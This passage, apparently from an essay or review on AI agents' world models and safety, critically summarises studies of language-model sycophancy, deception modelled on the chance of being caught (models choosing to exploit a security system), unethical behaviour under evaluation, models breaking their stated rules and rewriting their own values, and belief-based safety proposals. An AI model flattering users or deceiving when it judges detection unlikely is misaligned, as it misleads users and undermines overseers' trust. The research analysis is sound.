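A driver has two routes to work. Route A takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20, but he believes it takes 40, so he takes route A every day. This is the best choice according to his world model, but it loses him ten minutes a day. He doesn't discover the error because he only observes route A, and every trip confirms his prediction about it.

He is not a counterexample to Richens and colleagues' theorem, because he is competent only at the goal of getting to work. If he had to arrive within 25 minutes, he would think it impossible and fail, although route B would get him there in time. The theorem applies only to agents that also do reasonably well at goals like this one.

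One trip along route B would correct his belief, and whether he should make it depends on how sure he is. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that B takes 20 minutes and a 90% chance that it takes 40. If he tries it once and is right, he loses ten minutes, for an expected loss of nine. If he is wrong, he saves ten minutes on that trip and every later one, for an expected saving of one minute per trip. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if he has more than nine trips ahead of him. If he is certain that B takes 40 minutes, he will never see a reason to try it.

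### Models that cannot be right

The driver could accept the truth if he saw evidence for it. An agent with a *misspecified* model has a deeper problem, because its set of hypotheses doesn't contain the truth. Suppose an agent can only consider hypotheses in which a coin lands heads at most 10% of the time, but the coin lands heads 80% of the time. However many tosses the agent sees, it will settle on 10%, the hypothesis closest to the truth.

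The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed a theory of how such agents behave in the long run. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply it to language models. The agent goes round a loop:

1. It takes actions, choosing some more often than others.
2. The world responds to those actions according to the true probabilities Q, which the agent doesn't know.
3. The agent comes to believe whichever of its models fits these results best.
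4. It takes the action that is best according to that model, which produces new data.

The standard measure of fit in step 3 is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For an action *a*, possible results *y* and a model Q_θ with parameter θ, it is

D(a, θ) = Σ Q(y | a) × ln [Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a)]

D(a, θ) is zero if the model θ gives every result of action a its true probability, and it grows as the model's predictions get worse. The agent settles on the θ that minimises the average of D(a, θ), weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Actions it never takes have zero weight, so the best-fitting model can be very wrong about them.

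An action is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if always taking it produces data that support some belief under which the action is best. Both of the driver's routes are equilibria. If he always takes A, he can keep believing that B takes 40 minutes, and if he always takes B, he learns that it takes 20. A Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the best predictions the agent's models allow, which may be bad, whereas the agents in a subjective embedded equilibrium must predict correctly what will happen.

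Some agents never settle on one action, so Esponda and Pouzo also define *rationalizable* actions. To find them, we start with the set of all actions and keep only those that are best under at least one belief that data from actions in the current set could support. We repeat this until no more actions are removed. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under suitable assumptions, a Bayesian learner will in the long run take only rationalizable actions, though a particular learner may eventually give up some of these too.

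### When approval is the only evidence

Xu and colleagues first use the theory to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train these models on human ratings, and raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. In Xu and colleagues' model, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects her, then learns whether she approved. The true chance of approval is p_S if the agent agrees and p_H if it corrects her.

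The agent assumes that these two chances add up to 1. If agreeing earns approval with probability θ, it thinks that correcting must earn approval with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both answers or neither. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting value is

θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

It agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects if θ is below 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 80% of corrections. Correcting is better, but an agent that always agrees will estimate that θ = 0.6, infer that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, and keep agreeing. An agent that always corrects will estimate that θ = 0.2 and keep correcting. The agent's starting habit determines which one survives. In this case, agreeing wins out if the agent starts by agreeing more than 75% of the time.

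If users approve of 20% of agreeable answers and 40% of corrections, neither habit can last. An agent that always agrees learns θ = 0.2 and switches to correcting, expecting approval 80% of the time. It then learns θ = 0.6 and switches back to agreeing.

| Chances of approval | Agent that assumes they add up to 1 | Agent that learns each one separately |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above 0.5, correcting below | agrees | agrees |
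| Correcting above 0.5, agreeing below | corrects | corrects |
| Both above 0.5 | settles on either | chooses the one with more approval |
| Both below 0.5 | keeps switching | chooses the one with more approval |

Trainers can therefore be sure that this agent will become honest only if they approve of most corrections and disapprove of most agreeable falsehoods. Rewarding honesty more than sycophancy is not enough. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, where a fluent falsehood replaces agreement and a less polished truth replaces correction.

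The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the two chances add up to 1, which makes 0.5 the boundary. Xu and colleagues assume this as a simple representative case and don't derive it from how language models work. A large network could easily track two separate approval rates.

Xu and colleagues tested the model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. A simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. It then received a score of 0 or 1, drawn at random according to p_S or p_H. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt included the results of the language model's last ten choices. They tried 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, with ten runs for each. They didn't retrain the language models, so any learning came from the history in the prompt.

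The results broadly matched the predictions. All six models nearly always corrected the user when correcting had a high approval rate and agreeing had a low one, and nearly always agreed when the rates were reversed. When both rates were high, how often they agreed varied widely. The models switched between answers most often when both rates were low.

These results don't show that the models held the misspecified beliefs the theory describes. Xu and colleagues left the models' pre-trained priors unchanged and argued that training on human feedback leads models to confuse satisfaction with agreement. They could have checked this by showing a model only the results of agreeing and asking how likely a correction was to earn approval. They also told the models in the prompt to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at what had been rewarded in the history, so a model that agreed because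 agreeing scored well was following its instructions.

Other kinds of learner could produce similar data. When both rates are high, agreeing works better in some combinations and correcting works better in others, so even an agent that learned both rates perfectly would agree in some and correct in others, which alone would create a wide spread. A model that had agreed ten times in a row would also have no results from correcting to learn from, like the driver, who can stay on route A without a misspecified model. The frequent switching when both rates are low is better evidence for the theory, but a learner that repeats what worked and changes after a failure would also switch often there.

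### The chance of being caught

Xu and colleagues' account of strategic deception concerns beliefs about risk. An agent can act honestly for a certain payoff of 10 or deceive for a payoff of 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. If *c* is the chance of being caught, deception is worth

100 × (1 − c) − 100 × c = 100 − 200c

This equals 10 when c = 0.45, so an agent that knows the true chance should deceive below 0.45 and be honest above it.

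The agent in the model can only believe values of *c* within some interval. If it deceives, it learns the true chance, or the nearest value its interval allows. If it never deceives, it gets no evidence, and any belief in the interval can survive. Suppose the true chance is above 0.45, so that honesty is in fact better. Its behavior then depends on where its interval lies:

| Interval of possible beliefs | Equilibrium | Rationalizable actions |
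|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 0.45 | deceive | deceive |
| On both sides of 0.45 | be honest | both |
| Entirely above 0.45 | be honest | be honest |

For example, an agent that can't believe the risk is above 0.1 expects to gain 80 each time it deceives. If the true risk is 0.9, it loses 80 on average and never learns to stop, even though its choices fit its model perfectly.

Xu and colleagues call honesty "brittle" when the interval spans the threshold, because an honest agent gathers no evidence against the belief that deception is safe. This is true of an agent that forgets. But a Bayesian agent with the interval from 0.1 to 0.6 that remembered all its attempts would stop deceiving for good, even though deception is rationalizable here. A true risk of 0.9 would drive its belief towards 0.6, and deception would then be worth −20 to it.

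In the second experiment, the same six models chose between EXPLOIT, which tried to get around a security system, and REPORT, which was safe. The payoffs were those above. Xu and colleagues varied the true chance of being caught from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, again with runs of 50 rounds and a memory of ten. They gave each model one of three system prompts, which are the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts:

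- The *overconfident* prompt described a hacker who believed that security was weak. It put the risk of being caught below 10% and added that the model should rarely update this belief, "even after failures".
- The *conflicted* prompt told the model to estimate the risk from the observed frequency but to keep its estimate between 0.10 and 0.60.
- The *pessimistic* prompt described a cautious security researcher who put the risk above 90%. It also said, "Safety is your highest priority."

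Models with the overconfident prompt chose EXPLOIT nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught, while models with the pessimistic prompt almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. With the conflicted prompt, the rate of exploiting fell gradually as the risk rose, and often stayed above zero past a risk of 0.45. The models' short memory may explain part of this, since after ten honest rounds it no longer included any round in which they were caught.

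Xu and colleagues conclude that safety is "an internal property of the agent's priors" at least as much as a property of its environment. They measured how six models behaved under system prompts that specified what to believe and, in the overconfident case, included an instruction not to learn from failure. The results show that the models obeyed these prompts, but not that they were unable to represent the true risk, or that beliefs formed in training would resist evidence in the same way.

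The prompts also changed the model's instructions along with its beliefs. A model told to put safety first has a reason to choose REPORT whatever it thinks of the risk, so we can't attribute its honesty to pessimism alone. A fairer comparison would pair the safety instruction with a low risk estimate, and the high estimate with no safety instruction.

Even within the theory, priors alone don't determine whether an agent is honest, because the threshold depends on the payoffs. If successful deception had a payoff of 2,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to 1,990/2,100, or about 0.95. An agent that always estimated the risk at 0.9 would be honest at the lower payoff and deceptive at the higher one.

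### Designing the agent's beliefs

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose *subjective model engineering*, which means designing an agent so that it can't form beliefs that would make unsafe actions look worthwhile. They consider this more robust than adjusting rewards, since rewards that work in one setting may fail in another. They suggest three methods. Developers could give the system a separate module for assessing risk, whose estimates can't fall below a fixed minimum. They could add many more examples of failure and caution to the training data. Or they could find the circuits in a network that represent the chance of detection and stop them from representing low values.

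The experiments tested none of these methods because they used system prompts, and a system prompt does not remove any belief from a network's repertoire. A floor on one module's estimates would work only if the rest of the system relied on those estimates. A planner that saw the results of its own actions could learn the true risk from them.

The remedy also conflicts with capable agents' need for accurate models. Suppose the true chance of detection is 0.1 and the agent acts as if it were 0.9. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that the agent must do badly at some goals that depend on that chance, including harmless ones such as predicting how often a security system will miss an intruder. Developers who train the agent to succeed at those goals also train it to correct the belief that keeps it honest. If it corrects that belief, it will have no reason to be honest when deception would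 serve its goals, unless it cares about honesty for some other reason.

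## Do language models act on their own predictions and judgements?

Xu and colleagues gave their models beliefs to act on. Other researchers have asked language models for their own predictions and judgements, then compared the answers with what the models did. A mismatch may mean that a model acted against its own judgement, but it may also mean that the model described itself wrongly or followed a cue in the prompt. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a mismatch may also be an unusual answer that the model wouldn't repeat.

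### Predicting itself better than an outsider can

A model can often predict its own behavior without any special information about itself. For example, most models get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so anyone who knows this can predict most models fairly well. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, therefore tested whether a model could predict itself better than another model could. They fine-tuned one model (trained it further) to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second model predicted it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this suggests that the first model had information about itself that its behavior alone doesn't reveal.

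The two models may also have differed in ways unrelated to self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this objection and describes a test without fine-tuning. Models judged, for instance, whether a sentence was grammatical, and the researchers compared these judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

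A related explanation of Binder's result is that models are good at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because a model has the same learned concepts as the model it is predicting when that model is itself. The paper denies that this shows a model observing its own processing.

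A model's apparent self-knowledge is sometimes no more accurate than an outsider's judgement from the same evidence. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. A follow-up, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), had four models judge the temperature used for their own sentences and for other models' sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the models were no better at judging their own sentences, because their answers followed the style of the text rather than the temperature.

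Other results suggest that models have some self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose by randomly generated preference weights, then asked for the weights in a separate conversation. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense was not enough to infer them. But the training may also have taught the model a fact about its preferences, which it could later recall without observing how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer is more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. This held for every family of models tested, even when the other model was stronger.

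The broadest test so far found little self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations of behavior such as giving in to users, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back, then asked the model to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

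| What the predictor saw | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (a different model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

Asking a model about itself therefore predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers about *themselves* predicted its behavior even better, at 0.35, though this comparison is a little unfair because averaging removes noise. In a cleaner comparison, a model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behavior.

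Sampling noise doesn't explain these results, because the predictions were stable when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions, and they excluded cases where the behavior was too erratic to predict. A stronger reservation is that models behave so similarly on some evaluations that each has almost no distinctive behavior to predict. On others, most of the predictable variation was specific to the model, but in several of those the model saw only the opening of a long interaction.

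Wording affected predictions of harmful behavior, with models predicting rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Three models at or near the frontier, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, predicted their own behavior no more accurately than smaller models did. Newer models have superseded these three, and Binder's result comes from models several generations old.

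All these experiments test whether a model predicts its own behavior accurately, not whether its choices are coherent. A model that wrongly predicts it will stand by its answers has made a forecasting error, like the student who expects to skip studying and then studies. Training can improve the forecasts, but Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own record also changed its behavior, so its forecasts partly described how it behaved before the training. A forecast learned this way is accurate only if the training preserves the behavior it describes, much as an announced forecast must be a fixed point, matching what happens after people respond to it.

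### Choosing what it has worked out to be best

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model does what it has just calculated it should do. At each of 50 steps, the model could press one of several buttons whose average rewards were unknown. A standard method for such problems, *upper confidence bound*, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then presses the button with the highest score. The bonus is larger for buttons that have been pressed less often, so untried buttons come first.

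Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model calculated the right button 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it usually chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (58%) over the one with the highest score overall (21%). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%.

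The model ranked one option first and took another, but this may not be a failure at the moment of choice, because the prompt imposed the ranking method. The score does not predict the next reward, since it includes a bonus that deliberately rates little-tried buttons higher than their record supports. A model that expected more reward from a familiar button could have written out the scores as an exercise and then pressed the familiar one. If so, it disobeyed an instruction but did not act against its own prediction.

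Its reluctance also seems specific to untried buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. The smallest Gemma 2 model had the cruder problem of repeating an action 96% of the time if that action appeared many times in the prompt, whatever the reward. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues call for tests on frontier models.

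One direct way to test whether a model's choices match its credences is to ask it for probabilities and then offer it bets. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated both beliefs and preferences from outside. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, which was given a text map of a grid and had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

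They measured the gap in three steps:

1. They trained classifiers on the network's internal activity to estimate what it represented about its position, the key and the door.
2. They fitted a value function *g* to its moves, which gives each situation the value that best explains why the model moved as it did.
3. They compared the expected value of its actual move *a* with that of the best available move *b*:

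gap = max_b E[g(b)] − E[g(a)]

E[g(b)] is the average value of where move *b* leads, weighted by the estimated beliefs. If going up is worth 2 and the model goes left, which is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The classifiers located the model's position less precisely after the reasoning than before, so better information doesn't explain the improvement.

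The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though. In new situations, the value function predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among the four moves would get 25%, so much of the gap may be error in the estimated preferences. Okcu and colleagues also fitted a separate value function for each stage, so the two numbers may not be on the same scale.

The model also sometimes walked into walls. In three illustrative cases, when asked in a separate run, it correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked. This is a clearer conflict between a predicted consequence and a choice, but three cases are too few to show how common it is. Because the runs were separate, the model may also not have predicted that the wall would block it when it chose the move.

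Okcu and colleagues then interrupted the model as it reasoned and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model stated a choice while reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). An observer can therefore predict the model's move while it is still reasoning.

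These changes of preference seldom came from correcting a fact. Of 682 changes, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of the model's six reports about its situation was correct. Adding text to the reasoning had a much stronger effect. When the researchers added one sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its leaning towards its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if it was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in fewer than 10% of cases.

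### Following the rules it states

Developers can also ask a model for its general rules. Mittal (*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, 2026) asked four models to describe their policy on 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them such requests in fresh conversations that did not mention the policy. The paper's consistency score is the share of requests on which a model did what its stated rule implied.

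| Model | Categories it claimed always to refuse | Consistency score | Refused, original wording | Refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

In most violations, a model claimed that it always refused a type of request and then complied. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, said it would never help with religious proselytising but did so every time it was tested. The reasoning model, o4-mini, followed its own rules most consistently. However, it gave no clear rule for 13 categories, and Mittal left those out of its score.

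The low scores depend heavily on rewording. The main test set contained 450 original requests and 9,000 reworded versions, so the score mostly measures whether a model still refuses a request when it is phrased differently. A model that doesn't recognise a disguised request breaks its rule by mistake. Mittal's software also counted a substantial answer as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases, so it would miss refusals worded in unusual ways.

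Sampling noise is a minor concern, because Mittal turned off random sampling and took the majority of three responses. The judge is a bigger concern. Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 as an outside judge to classify the stated policies and the unclear responses, but it was also one of the four models tested. All four models are now superseded.

These policies, like the forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar studied, are self-descriptions that the model gives in one conversation and can't see in the next. The mismatch shows that the descriptions are unreliable, but not that a model consults its rule and then overrides it.

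Models seem to act on a written statement more reliably when it is in their context. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, put a short statement of values in a file that coding agents read at the start of every session. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, repeatedly improved a program for a contest problem about drawing a polygon. Some agents got a statement favouring openness, which meant preferring bold changes, and others got one favouring conservation, which meant reusing proven methods. All ten openness agents ended up with a more flexible search method, and all ten conservation agents kept a simpler one based on columns. This is good evidence that the statements guided the work, but the researchers wrote them, so it shows that the agents followed instructions rather than acted on their own judgements.

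### Rewriting its own instructions

Researchers can test something closer to reflective consistency, an agent's approval of its own decision rule, by letting a model edit the text that guides it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) started six models with an empty system prompt. Each model wrote a prompt for itself, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted a new version or declared that it had finished. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro, all since superseded. Each had three runs with no goal, three with the goal of making itself happier and three with the goal of making itself better.

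Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one run of nine, and in another it was still rewriting its prompt after 101 versions. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs when they had no goal, but in only 7 of 18 when Stroganov told them to create a better version of themselves. A model that keeps revising may therefore be following instructions rather than expressing dissatisfaction with its current prompt.

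Clarity, curiosity and honesty were values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. Individual value words appeared and disappeared, and 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four basic groups of these words at some point. But no model adopted deception or power as a value.

This persistence is weaker evidence of stable goals than it may seem, because the models could change only their prompts and the same trained network wrote every version. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without the rewriting exercise, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models' final prompts. The values probably came from training, which the exercise did not alter. The chess program had much more control over itself because it could change its utility function.

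Stroganov also checked whether the changes in the "better version" runs were improvements. He had the model answer one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, running on the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a verdict only if it was the same both times.

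| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each model had approved all these new versions when it adopted them. Grok-4 called one change "a genuine step forward", although the change only added the words "health literacy" to a list. In the blind test, GPT-5.1 preferred its old version more than twice as often as the new one. So its judgement of a successor depended on whether it knew which answers were the successor's. This inconsistency occurs in the step where an agent ranks a replacement by its present standards.

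The numbers are small, however. If GPT-5.1's 11 consistent verdicts were coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. GPT-4o's result is also ambiguous because it changed its verdict every time the answers swapped places, as if it always preferred the answer in the same position. Its revisions may have made no difference, or it may have been unable to detect one. A different judge could help settle which.

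None of the 631 notes and explanations from the "better version" runs mentioned that an apparent improvement in the models' own tests might be due to chance.

Liang and colleagues also tried letting their coding agents edit the values they had started with. Each condition had ten runs, with these average scores on the contest problem:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent may revise them |
|---|---|---|
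| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

Openness agents did worse when they could revise their values, and conservation agents did better. The revised statements often grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task. So the agents changed the values they were given, whereas a reflectively stable agent would have kept them. But the editable values were text in a file, and the agents' main assignment was to raise a score. An agent that rewrites "reuse proven methods" into advice about polygons may have kept the goal of raising the score and edited the text to serve it.

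Chance may explain part of the narrowing. Openness had the highest average in the first experiment and conservation the lowest, so a repeat would probably have brought both closer to the middle even without any revisions. Chance is unlikely to explain the original difference, since every openness agent with fixed values outscored every conservation agent. Liang and colleagues ran the revision experiment on only this problem and did not let the agents revise their safety rules.

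## Safety proposals that rely on what an agent understands

Liang and colleagues' coding agents could read a statement of values, apply it to their work and then rewrite it to suit the task. Language models know a great deal about what people value, and several safety proposals try to use that knowledge. Each proposal has to explain how understanding what people want would lead a system to act on it.

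### Knowing what people want and wanting it

An agent uses its world model only to predict what its options will lead to, and it ranks the results by its own utilities. This is a problem for the simplest hope about safety, that an accurate enough world model is sufficient to make an agent safe. People are part of the world, so an accurate model includes what they want, but an agent's choices can agree with that model without respecting those wants.

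Suppose two machines each control a tonne of steel, and both are 99% sure that their owner wants a footbridge. One assigns utility 1 to the owner getting what he wants and 0 otherwise. The other assigns utility 1 to each paperclip, and its steel is enough to make a million.

| | Build the bridge | Make paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that values what its owner wants | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Machine that values paperclips | 0 | 1,000,000 |

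Each machine chooses the best option according to its own predictions, and both predict the owner equally well. More evidence about him would not change the second machine's decision. It might even use its knowledge of him to predict when he would try to interfere.

Better understanding improves the first machine. If it had thought its owner wanted paperclips and then learned about the footbridge, it would change its plan. So learning what people want can correct an agent that already cares about what they want, but it doesn't make an agent care.

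Philosophers known as motivational internalists would dispute this. They hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved at least a little to do it. On their view, someone who calls cruelty wrong but feels no aversion to it has only learned how other people use the word. A machine that truly understood why the bridge matters would then have some motive to build it. Opponents point to people with severe depression, who may judge that they ought to help a friend but feel no motivation to do so.

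Even if the internalists are right, a designer can't rely on their view without a way to tell whether a machine has the right kind of understanding. The paperclip machine could predict everything its owner wants, says and regrets, because these are facts about him. Hieronymi's tennis player could ask whether she *will* lose, which is a matter of prediction, or whether *to* lose, which is a matter of decision. A machine could likewise know everything that people count as a reason without ever asking what to do given those reasons, and tests of its predictions would not reveal whether it asks. Even if its understanding did give it some motive to act on those reasons, that motive could be too weak to outweigh its goal of making paperclips.

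Another reply appeals to how developers build language models. The models first learn concepts from human writing, and developers then train them to behave as people prefer, so the easiest way for training to produce kind behavior may be to use the concept of kindness the network already has. This is plausible, and it would make good values easier to instil. But training would still supply the motive, and if raters reward flattery, training could use the network's concept of flattery instead.

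### Choosing goals from what a system has learned

Some researchers accept that understanding a concept doesn't by itself motivate a system to pursue it. They would let the system learn about the world first, and then they would find the concept they want among those it has learned and make that concept its goal. They propose this instead of rewarding good behavior, which leaves open which feature of that behavior the system will come to value.

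How researchers would do this depends on the system. Some learners have a separate component that rates situations as good or bad. Researchers could prompt such a learner to think about a concept, identify the resulting activity in the network, and strengthen its connections to the rating component so that the component rates the concept highly. In a system that plans by searching, they could make the concept the target of the search. With a language model, they could state the goal in words, but this is the least direct method because the model must already be disposed to follow the instruction. When a parent tells a child not to hit people, the child understands the goal but may obey only because he wants the parent's approval.

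*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, works out a version for a system that serves one person, the operator:

1. Developers train a world model only to predict observations.
2. One program finds the operator in the world model and estimates her policy.
3. Another program infers which utility function that policy serves.
4. A planner searches for actions whose predicted results that utility function ranks highly.

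Step 3 has to allow for human mistakes. The proposal favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator serves well. One way to combine the two is

weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / r(U)

Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the utility function U, and r(U) is the chance that a randomly chosen policy would serve U better than hers does. Suppose she saves most of her salary but sometimes buys things on impulse:

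| What she might want | K | r | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 |
| To save, except on the days she bought something | 30 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0009 |

The second hypothesis fits her behavior better but takes 20 more bits to describe, so the first is about a thousand times as likely overall. The method therefore treats her impulse purchases as lapses. If she shopped more often, though, the method might instead choose a simple utility function that rewards shopping, even if she would reject it.

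The proposal is safe only if step 2 finds the right agent and step 3 finds goals she would endorse. *Finding Goals in the World Model* warns that the search might turn up chess programs or thermometers, which can have simpler goals than people and achieve those goals more effectively. The concept also has to keep its meaning. If the network keeps learning, activity that once represented what the operator wants might come to represent what she could be persuaded to say. The planner would then pursue a different goal even though nobody had changed its instructions. Two of the contributors came to think the main problem was instead that parts of the system might develop goals of their own during training.

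### Treating goals as beliefs

Another approach does not separate the part that predicts from the part that ranks. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it, such as "I will pick up that glass of water". This is similar to Velleman's definition of an intention. It defines a goal as a belief that the system considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because the sun will rise whatever the system does.

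This definition counts expected side effects as goals. A woman who drives to work correctly expects her driving to wear down her tyres, but she isn't trying to wear them down. If someone gave her tyres that never wore out, she would be pleased, whereas a person who wanted worn tyres would look for another way to wear them down. For safety, developers need to know which of a system's expected effects it would find another way to bring about if the first way failed.

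The post supports its view with a study of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind researchers. The model often recognised that a test was artificial but still behaved unethically, about a quarter of the time when it thought someone was evaluating it. The post argues that an agent with stable preferences would not behave so differently across scenarios, whereas a predictor would continue each scene in whatever way fits it best. But stable preferences could produce the same pattern. Someone who would never hurt a real person may play a villain in a game because she expects that nobody will be hurt.

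Merging goals with beliefs also requires a rule for how goals lead to action. In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, an agent represents a goal as a belief with an artificially high credence and adjusts its other beliefs to fit. The student from the earlier examples has credence 0.9 that she will pass if she studies, 0.2 that she will pass if she doesn't, and 0.1 that she will study. Her credence that she will pass is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Suppose she sets it to 0.76 because she wants to pass. Her beliefs fit together again if she raises her credence that she will study to 0.8:

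0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

If having that credence makes it accurate, she will now probably study. But the 0.8 comes only from the arbitrary choice of 0.76, and if passing is all she wants, she should study for certain. If she set her credence in passing to 0.95, even certainty that she will study would justify only 0.9. To reach 0.95, she would have to become more optimistic about the exam itself, which is wishful thinking.

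A possible repair is to pull the credence gently upward instead of setting it to a fixed value. Evidence about the exam constrains the 0.9 and the 0.2, but nothing comparable constrains a self-fulfilling credence about studying, so nearly all the change occurs in that credence. This proposal is still a sketch, and an agent that works this way might settle on one self-fulfilling belief when another would have been better.

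Even if goals are beliefs, a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. For example, it can have excellent evidence that its owner wants a footbridge while nothing raises its credence that it will build one. Safety then depends on which credences its designers or its training raise. Raising its credence that people will approve of what it does could lead the system to behave well, to mislead people or to deceive itself.

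Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, would write an agent's beliefs and preferences as sentences, so that people can read them and correct them separately. Agents at higher levels pass preferences down to agents below them, with human values at the top. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is the sum of two terms:

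- *ambiguity*, or how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the state of the world
- *risk*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outcomes it predicts from those it prefers

Much depends on how the preferences are specified. Suppose they assign probability 0.99 to "nobody gets hurt" and 0.01 to "somebody gets hurt", and that ambiguity is zero.

| Predicted chance that somebody gets hurt | Risk |
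|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 |

The agent avoids the reckless plan, but it slightly prefers a 1% chance of injury to none, because that matches the stated preference exactly. Changing 0.99 to 1 would not help much, because every plan with any risk would then be infinitely bad.

Wen's safety claim also assumes that the sentences an agent writes about its preferences are the ones that guide it. Mittal found that language models often break the rules they state. Wen raises a similar worry about rival methods, which might teach a model to give safe-sounding answers that don't match its behavior. Wen also expects that these agents may develop strategies for preserving themselves, and relies on the requirement that they state such aims openly in words. Wen's paper reports no experiments.

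### Keeping the world model and leaving out the goals

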